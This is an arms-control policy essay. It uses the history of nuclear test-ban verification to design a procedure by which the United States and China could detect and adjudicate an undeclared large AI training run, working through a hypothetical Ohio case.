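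Verification proposals differ on how large an operation must be before it is monitored. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to activity that uses thousands of advanced chips for months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller users. Scher and Thiergart worry that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could combine to carry out a forbidden run, so monitors might have to cover relatively small sites too. Harack and colleagues plan for the same danger. If spreading a run over many sites becomes practical, the narrower system could miss the most determined cheats. The wider system would need far more inspectors and give every state more reasons to object. The right scale will probably depend on progress in distributed training.

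Baker's earlier *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) is more hopeful. It argues that nuclear inspectors have managed problems as hard as those AI monitors are likely to face, but only with preparation. For AI, this would mean developing checks that protect secrets and setting up an incomplete system early, so that governments could close its gaps quickly once they wanted to. Such preparation at least has influential backers. According to Amodo, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support work on tools for pacing AI development.

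All of these studies except the UN brief come mainly from Western institutions. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November, has both Chinese and Western authors, and its conclusions are more cautious. It discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and concludes that they vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, more testing and the involvement of public authorities. It gives no date by which verification might be ready. It also considers how the two countries could develop the tools in a way that both trust. After the H20 dispute, China seems unlikely to accept tools that it had no part in making.

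## A procedure from anomaly to finding that rivals could accept

Even if American and Chinese engineers built monitoring devices together, someone would still have to decide what a strange reading meant. The United States and the Soviet Union argued for fourteen years over readings of the size of underground nuclear explosions, although both had good instruments throughout.

### How legal tests came to look illegal

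The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in 1974, limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. American analysts estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves that reached stations outside the Soviet Union. They used an equation of this form, as van der Vink and Paine explain in *The Politics of Verification* (1993):

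magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + bias correction

The constants A and B came from past explosions of known size, mostly in Nevada. The rock deep under Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs part of the waves. The rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan absorbs less, so the same bomb produces stronger signals there. Americans had known about this effect since 1965, when they set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska and the Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons.

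When the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration protested in private, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's own scientific panel agreed unanimously that the formula needed a correction, but it recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested because it didn't want to miss a real violation. If conditions in Kazakhstan had been exactly like those in Alaska, the full correction would have divided each estimate by 3.75. Half of it, on a logarithmic scale, would have divided each estimate by the square root of 3.75, or about 1.9, so a legal test of 100 kilotons would still have been estimated at more than 190.

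From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. In *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (1987), the geologist Jack Evernden and the physicist Gerald Marsh attributed the false charges to a failure to account for differences between the two test sites. Supporters of the charges replied that nobody knew the right correction. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* called any such figure "at best an educated guess". That objection was reasonable while Americans had no data from a Soviet explosion of known size, but it implied that nobody could tell whether a violation had occurred, so it didn't justify calling one likely. According to van der Vink and Paine, the estimates for Soviet tests all fell within the scatter expected if every test had been legal.

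American officials also misdescribed the uncertainty. Their method was accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of readings for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300. A Pentagon official told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. But a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 or below, and about the same chance of being measured above 600, so a government planning to cheat could not rely on a low reading.

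To remedy this, the treaty required each side to give the other the true yields of two explosions from each distinct testing area. But the exchange was due only once the treaty was ratified, and some senators opposed ratification because they doubted the measurements. The two sides exchanged the data in June 1988, more than twelve years after the limit took effect.

### The experiment of 1988

President Reagan wanted to measure the yield of nuclear tests with a system called CORRTEX instead of distant seismometers. Engineers lowered a cable into a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and calculated the yield from how fast the shock wave crushed it. At the Washington summit in December 1987, the American and Soviet governments agreed to try their methods side by side. According to Reagan Library (1988), the Americans hoped this would persuade Moscow to accept CORRTEX.

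The Joint Verification Experiment consisted of one explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and one at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, the following month. The American and Soviet teams each brought their own equipment to both tests. The manager of the Nevada test told the Los Angeles Times that it cost $25 million and had no purpose except to try out the monitors (*Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*). At Semipalatinsk, the Soviet hosts let the Americans drill the measuring hole with an American rig.

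The Nevada results embarrassed the Americans. CORRTEX reportedly measured 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while distant Soviet seismometers measured 140, the yield the Americans had planned. The Soviet news agency TASS ran the headline "American CORRTEX Registers American 'Violation'". The US State Department replied that the test was within the limit, which was very probably true, since CORRTEX was accurate only to within about 30%. But for seven years American officials had refused to interpret Soviet results as generously.

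In February 1990 the Bush administration's compliance report dropped the word "likely", and the treaty came into force that December. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits the trial with making ratification possible. Van der Vink and Paine argue instead that some officials promoted CORRTEX to postpone a complete ban, since it needs a hole beside the bomb and so can't detect a secret test. Paine worked for an environmental group that wanted a ban, but a former Pentagon official made much the same argument in 1988. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), found that well-calibrated seismometers would have been about as good as CORRTEX. Washington and Moscow therefore needed to be allowed to measure an explosion on each other's territory more than they needed a new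 instrument, and Mikhail Gorbachev's government was willing to allow it.

AI monitors could copy this cheaply. Each country would train a model of known size in one of its own data centres while the other's engineers measured the power use and network traffic and checked the logs. At the speeds assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁵ operations would occupy 100,000 chips for about three days. That would cost about $14 million if a chip rents for two dollars an hour. Both sides would then know, before anyone had made an accusation, how far off their estimates tend to be.

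### Data for everyone, judgement for governments

Seismologists had been working together long before 1988. In 1976, diplomats in Geneva accepted a Swedish proposal to set up a Group of Scientific Experts to study how countries could jointly detect nuclear tests. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2019) notes that politicians were deadlocked over whether a complete ban could be verified. The group had no power to settle that, so it spent twenty years specifying stations and running global trials of data exchange. *GSETT 3* (1994) described the third trial as a realistic test of collecting and distributing data quickly. Governments eventually negotiated a complete ban, which opened for signature in 1996, and took much of its monitoring system from the group's designs.

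The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna now runs that system, with 307 of its 337 planned facilities certified. It sends the data to every member that wants it and leaves governments to judge what an event was. An accused state therefore can't complain that its accuser is hiding the readings, and the organisation never has to accuse a member of lying.

An American accusation against China tested this arrangement in 2026. On 6 February Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, said that China had conducted a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 using "decoupling", which means setting off a bomb in a large cavity to muffle it. China's foreign ministry called this completely groundless and a pretext for resuming American tests (Liang, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, 2026). CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, said the same day that its stations had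 detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion. Eleven days later he added that they had picked up two very small events, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500 tonnes of TNT at which the network can identify a nuclear test, and CTBTO could not assess their cause with confidence (CTBTO, 2026).

JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) sets the two statements side by side. They are consistent, though either government could quote the one it prefers. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found a signal that could have come from an explosion or an earthquake and said it could neither confirm nor refute the charge. Satellite images didn't help either, according to CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*. On this evidence, nobody outside the two governments knows whether the charge is true.

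The treaty allows on-site inspections to find out more, but only once it is in force. Nine of the 44 countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Negotiators repeated the mistake of 1974 by making the means of resolving doubts depend on ratification. Under an AI agreement, calibration runs and clarification requests should begin when governments sign.

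American officials say that China refused to allow seismic stations as close to its Lop Nur test site as those the United States allows near Nevada, according to the Star Tribune. CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) relays a CNN report that Chinese officials raised the broader idea of mutual visits to nuclear laboratories this year. No joint experiment has followed. On 30 September the United States set off a non-nuclear explosion underground to improve its detection of small tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). The explosion gives Beijing no new reason to trust American readings, though Washington will learn from it.

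### Three inspections or seven

Better measurements would not have settled how much doubt a government should tolerate. In early 1963 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that neither number came from a seismologist. The two sides also disagreed about procedures, the talks failed, and that year's treaty left underground tests legal. Between 1976 and 1990 alone, the two countries carried out about 500 of them.

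A rough calculation shows why the experts could not choose between three and seven inspections. Suppose seismometers recorded 50 ambiguous events a year, and a cheat hid five tests among them. Three random inspections would have a 28% chance of hitting at least one test, and seven would have a 55% chance. An official who thinks a one-in-four risk of public exposure would deter Moscow can accept three, while one who fears a single hidden test will reject both. The Office of Technology Assessment likewise concluded that calling a treaty verifiable or unverifiable requires a value judgement.

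Around 1960, opponents of a nuclear test ban seized on new findings about the limits of seismology as conclusive proof that nobody could verify one, according to the National Academies' *Nuclear Arms Control*. Negotiators of an AI agreement should expect opponents to use the limits of detection in the same way. It would help to write down the tolerated risk as a minimum chance of detection, such as a 90% chance of catching a training run of a given size within two weeks. Opponents could still call the number too low, but they would have to do so before the signing.

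### An undeclared run in Ohio

Suppose the United States and China agree to declare every training run above 10²⁵ operations before it starts, and never to exceed 10²⁶. Suppose also that an American company has 100,000 chips at a site in Ohio, which it has declared as a site for answering customers' questions. One night it secretly starts training a model on all of them. Under the earlier assumptions about speed, the site performs about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations a day.

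| Day | What happens | Operations so far |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The run passes the declaration limit | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| 7 | A weekly check triggers the procedure, and both governments receive the data | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 10 | The American explanation is due | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 12 | Inspectors enter the site | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 19 | The analysts finish | 6.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 21 | The written finding comes out | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |
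| 29 | The run passes the absolute limit | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |

These deadlines are short but plausible. The test-ban treaty gives a state 72 hours to explain a suspicious event and requires inspectors to arrive within six days of the request. Even if the deadlines were met, governments would have only eight days between the finding and the forbidden model. Without the lower declaration limit, the company would have broken no rule until day 29. The OPCW took almost five years to say who had attacked Douma, and at that speed an AI inspectorate would report its finding long after the forbidden model existed.

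### What sets the procedure off

The procedure could start with an accusation by one government, a decision by a joint secretariat, or a rule that acts automatically when readings cross an agreed line. Accusations have a poor record. The Chemical Weapons Convention has allowed any member to demand a "challenge inspection" of another since 1997, but no member has done so. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Erik Andersson Sundén, Erik Leklem and Yatharth Maheshwari of Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre, argues that states don't ask for such inspections when the suspect has a powerful patron, so verification can't depend on anyone's willingness to accuse. It proposes that unusual readings of computing activity trigger inspections automatically.

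That argument fits a treaty with many members better than a deal between the United States and China, which accuse each other readily. For those two, automatic triggers would answer China's complaint about selective exposure, because the accuser could not choose its target if both sides had set the triggers in advance. An innocent state also need not treat an automatic request for information as an insult.

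The drawback is false alarms. Even at the earlier rate of one false flag in 900 audits, monitors who checked 200 sites every week would raise about a dozen false alarms a year. The 1974 treaty's accompanying understanding allowed one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year, a provision officials called the "whoops" clause. An AI agreement needs a similar allowance with a specified number.

A cheat can also stay just below a fixed trigger. The parties should therefore keep accusation as a second route, for tips from insiders and spies, and require the accuser to give the inspectors something they can check.

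### Data and a deadline

When the alarm goes off on day 7, both governments should receive the same files at the same time. The accused government could then not complain that its accuser was withholding evidence, a complaint China fairly made over Volt Typhoon.

Washington and Beijing could share the raw readings, a summary, or only the answer to an agreed question, such as whether the power use fits the declared work. Raw readings are the hardest to dispute but reveal the most about the site. A sensible compromise is to share a summary and give both sides hashes of the raw readings, so that inspectors can later check any part of the readings against the hashes.

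The United States then has 72 hours to explain. The readings might come from a faulty meter, a large customer's unusual job, or a permitted run that a clerk forgot to declare. Private questions are easy to ignore, as the Carter administration found, so the request needs a deadline and a published record of whether it was answered. A similar duty to respond would also have helped Australia in the Medicare case.

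Asking first gives a guilty company three days to wipe its machines. The hashes limit that risk, because the company can destroy its logs but can't replace them with invented ones. If the logs are missing, the company has broken a separate duty to keep them, and that breach is much easier to prove than a training run.

### Whose inspectors, and what if nobody lets them in

On day 12 inspectors arrive under managed access. They might be Chinese officials, staff of an international body, or both. The Uppsala study covered 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In two-party treaties, states inspected each other under 95% of the mechanisms, and 4.9% used institutional inspectors, who work for an organisation. In treaties with many members, 47.4% used institutional inspectors. Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often.

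Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty with many members needs its own inspectorate, modelled partly on the OPCW. The figures support this as a description of what states have usually done, but they don't show which model worked better. The figures also rest on few cases, since 4.9% of the two-party mechanisms is at most four of the 99. The team argues more persuasively that hundreds of countries can't all inspect one another, and that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as politics.

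The two powers, however, have reason to prefer their own inspectors. Russia trusted no inspector it could not control, and Beijing would probably believe a Chinese engineer's account of the Ohio site over anyone else's. But if only Chinese engineers go in, third countries will hear the result from an interested party. Brazil and Argentina, which once ran competing secret nuclear programmes, found a useful compromise in the early 1990s. Each country's inspectors check the other's plants and report to a joint agency. The United States and China could do the same, with a few witnesses from other countries.

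The company or the US government might refuse entry. How much a refusal counts as evidence depends on how often innocent states refuse. Suppose a cheating state would refuse inspectors 90% of the time and an innocent state, worried about spies, 30% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 3, and an official who began with a 5% suspicion should raise it to about 14%. If the agreement offers an inspection that both sides have tried out on their own sites, innocent states might refuse only 5% of the time. If cheating states still refuse 90% of the time, the ratio becomes 18 and the suspicion rises to almost 50%. Making access less intrusive therefore makes refusal stronger evidence of cheating, and it is a better use of effort than arguing over what Syria's refusals proved.

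Even at 50%, refusal should not lead to a finding that a forbidden run took place. It is more accurate to find, as nuclear inspectors do, that the agency is unable to verify, and the agreement can attach consequences to that finding alone. It can also require a state that blocks one kind of access to offer another way of answering the question, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. For example, American officials could keep inspectors out of the machine room but let them re-run sampled jobs somewhere else.

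### Three teams and a sealed envelope

American analysts, Chinese analysts and a third team should then analyze the same records separately. Unlike at Salisbury, the accuser and the accused would each receive a full set of the records. In 1988 the Soviet and American measurements differed by 10% or more, but this didn't matter because everyone could see that both fell within known errors.

Separate methods also sharpen the answer. Van der Vink and Paine give a formula for combining measurements whose errors are independent. If each of Z methods is accurate to within a factor K, together they are accurate to within

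K^(1/√Z)

Estimates of a training run's size from its power use, its network traffic and its logs might each be wrong by a factor of two. If their errors were independent, an estimate combining all three would be wrong by a factor of about 1.5. If the site's operator had tampered with all three, the errors would not be independent and this calculation would not apply.

The organisers should mix in some fake cases, as the OPCW does with its control samples. They should give both governments a hash of the answers beforehand and reveal the answers when the teams finish. This precaution would have made it hard for Russia to present the Salisbury control sample as suppressed evidence.

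Finding the third team would be difficult. Few countries outside the United States and China have enough people who understand large training runs, and most of those countries are American allies. After the Korean War, each side chose two countries for a neutral commission to watch over the armistice. Sweden and Switzerland tended to disagree with Poland and Czechoslovakia about what they saw, and in 1956 the American-led command ended the commission's inspections in the South. It would be better for each government to strike names from a long list of individual experts, years before any dispute, and to draw the team from the names left. Some of these experts would still favor one side, but neither government could say that the other had chosen them.

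### The finding and its dissents

The day 21 report should answer only whether the site carried out an undeclared run above 10²⁵ operations between two dates. It should use the agreement's standard of proof, so that nobody can demand "incontrovertible" evidence after seeing the result. Analysts who disagree should write down why, and the majority should reply in the same document. Otherwise the dissent may leak, as it did over Douma.

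A hostile ministry will quote published dissent without the reply, much as China's virus centre misused Mandiant's caveat, but it can do the same with leaked dissent.

It is harder to decide whether the same body should also assign blame. The OPCW's split between fact-finding and identification let members agree on the chemistry of Douma while they disputed who was responsible, but the second team inherited the first team's samples and mistakes, and its report came almost four years after the first. The CTBTO assigns no blame at all, which protects the organisation but leaves small, disputed events unresolved.

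For training runs, the drafters can avoid most of the problem by making each state responsible for every large run on its territory, whoever ordered it. The finding about Ohio would then establish a breach without proof of what officials in Washington knew. Governments will resist this rule because it makes them responsible for companies that deceive them. But members of the Chemical Weapons Convention already accept a similar rule, since they must declare what their private chemical plants produce. A company that rents chips in a third country would still escape the rule unless that country joined or states were also responsible for their own companies' runs abroad.

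Separate bodies make more sense for violations that depend on intent, such as an attack by an AI agent. Technical staff can establish what the agent did, and a panel with lawyers and intelligence officers can consider who is responsible, so disputes over responsibility don't delay the technical report.

### What governments do with it

The finding leaves the decision to governments, and they can make it then or in advance. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes agreeing early on warning signs and on which development steps would slow or stop when they appear. Since perfect verification is impossible, she aims to make cheating detectable and costly enough that complying is the rational choice. Daley wants graduated consequences such as extra inspections or a suspension of reciprocal market access. For the Ohio case the two governments could have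 signed something like this:

| Finding | What follows automatically |
|---|---|
| The site did what its owner declared | The file closes, and the monitors publish the cause of the false alarm |
| The team could not verify | Daily instead of weekly checks, until access is granted |
| An undeclared run between the two limits | The run stops, and the company declares it and opens its logs |
| A run above 10²⁶ | The other side may exceed the limit by the same amount |

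Automatic consequences shorten the eight days and stop a government from bargaining over a result that embarrasses an ally or a large company. They also make every mistake more damaging, so legislatures may refuse to ratify them, and the consequence in the last row could set off the race the agreement is meant to prevent. Fixing the mild consequences in advance and leaving the severe one to presidents seems more realistic.

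### Each assurance makes the other side more nervous

Mark Daley, an AI researcher at Canada's Western University, sees a cycle in a similar case. Each additional check shows a rival more of how a country builds its AI, so the country restricts what it hands over. This leaves doubt about whether it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement cite that doubt to demand stricter verification, which needs more access. Better technology doesn't stop the cycle, because the AI tools that find a hidden run in the data can also find other information there. A series of harmless-looking reports from chips could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of faulty chips could show how reliable a country's computers are. The country also has to worry about what future tools will extract from data its rival has stored.

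The Ohio procedure has this weakness. A dozen false alarms a year could mean a dozen visits to compliant sites, and a government that wanted to see a particular building might learn how to trigger an alarm there. An annual quota of visits would prevent that, but the negotiators would again be arguing over whether the number should be three or seven.

Daley suggests two ways to slow the cycle. First, monitoring systems should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and let the inspected state check what they collected and kept. He admits that nobody has shown such systems to work against a state adversary. Second, tests of possible ways to cheat should follow agreed rules, with disclosed funding and independent replication, so that an opponent can't present every imaginable trick as a fatal flaw. The American argument over seismic bias would have been shorter under such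 rules.

His objection is right about how the pressure builds, but the history he draws on also includes a case where it eased. The Soviet Union had long treated inspection as a cover for espionage, yet in 1988 it let American engineers drill beside a bomb at its main test site. The American instruments were as intrusive as before, but Gorbachev wanted an agreement more than he feared what they would reveal. Daley himself says that verification can't create a shared interest in restraint where none exists. The cycle will probably slow if Washington and Beijing ever want limits that much, but without that desire even a perfect filter won't get them to sign.

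### Pay, pace and a power that says no

An inspectorate would have trouble hiring. According to the Uppsala team, inspectors at the nuclear and chemical agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also loses experienced people because it limits staff to seven years. Governments could pay market rates. A hundred inspectors at a million dollars each would cost $100 million a year, roughly the OPCW's budget and a tiny fraction of the price of one large data centre. Borrowing engineers from the companies would be cheaper, but they would have their employers' secrets to protect and jobs there to return to.

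The rules would also become outdated quickly. The Uppsala team notes that the chemical inspectors' 1997 procedures still largely hold, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. If developers learn to get the same ability from a tenth of the computing, the Ohio company could stay under both limits and still build the model the limits were supposed to catch. Negotiators would have to let a technical committee adjust the limits without a new ratification each time, an arrangement legislatures dislike.

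Preparation can't take twenty years, as it did for the seismologists. In 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommended that the US government build hardware testbeds and a fully verifiable data centre, and use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. It also recommended that Congress tighten chip controls and that intelligence agencies develop unilateral ways of monitoring foreign computing. Each item is defensible from an American point of view, but a Chinese official who reads the whole list will wonder whether the testbeds are for joint verification or for the controls and monitoring. A joint group of engineers with no mandate to negotiate, like the seismologists' group set up in Geneva in 1976, would be easier to trust.

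A great power can still reject a careful finding reached this way. In 1983 American satellites spotted a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the 1972 missile defence treaty did not permit one. Moscow insisted that it was for tracking objects in space. The evidence was about as good as satellite evidence gets, but the Soviet government denied the violation until October 1989, when its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar had broken the treaty. A better report would not have produced the admission any sooner, because the government made it only after deciding that the radar was no longer worth defending.

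If Washington rejected the finding about Ohio, nobody could force it to stop the run. But Beijing would know, with eight days to spare, what was being built. Other governments would have the records, the American analysts' dissent and the reply to it, so they could judge whether the dissent was sound.
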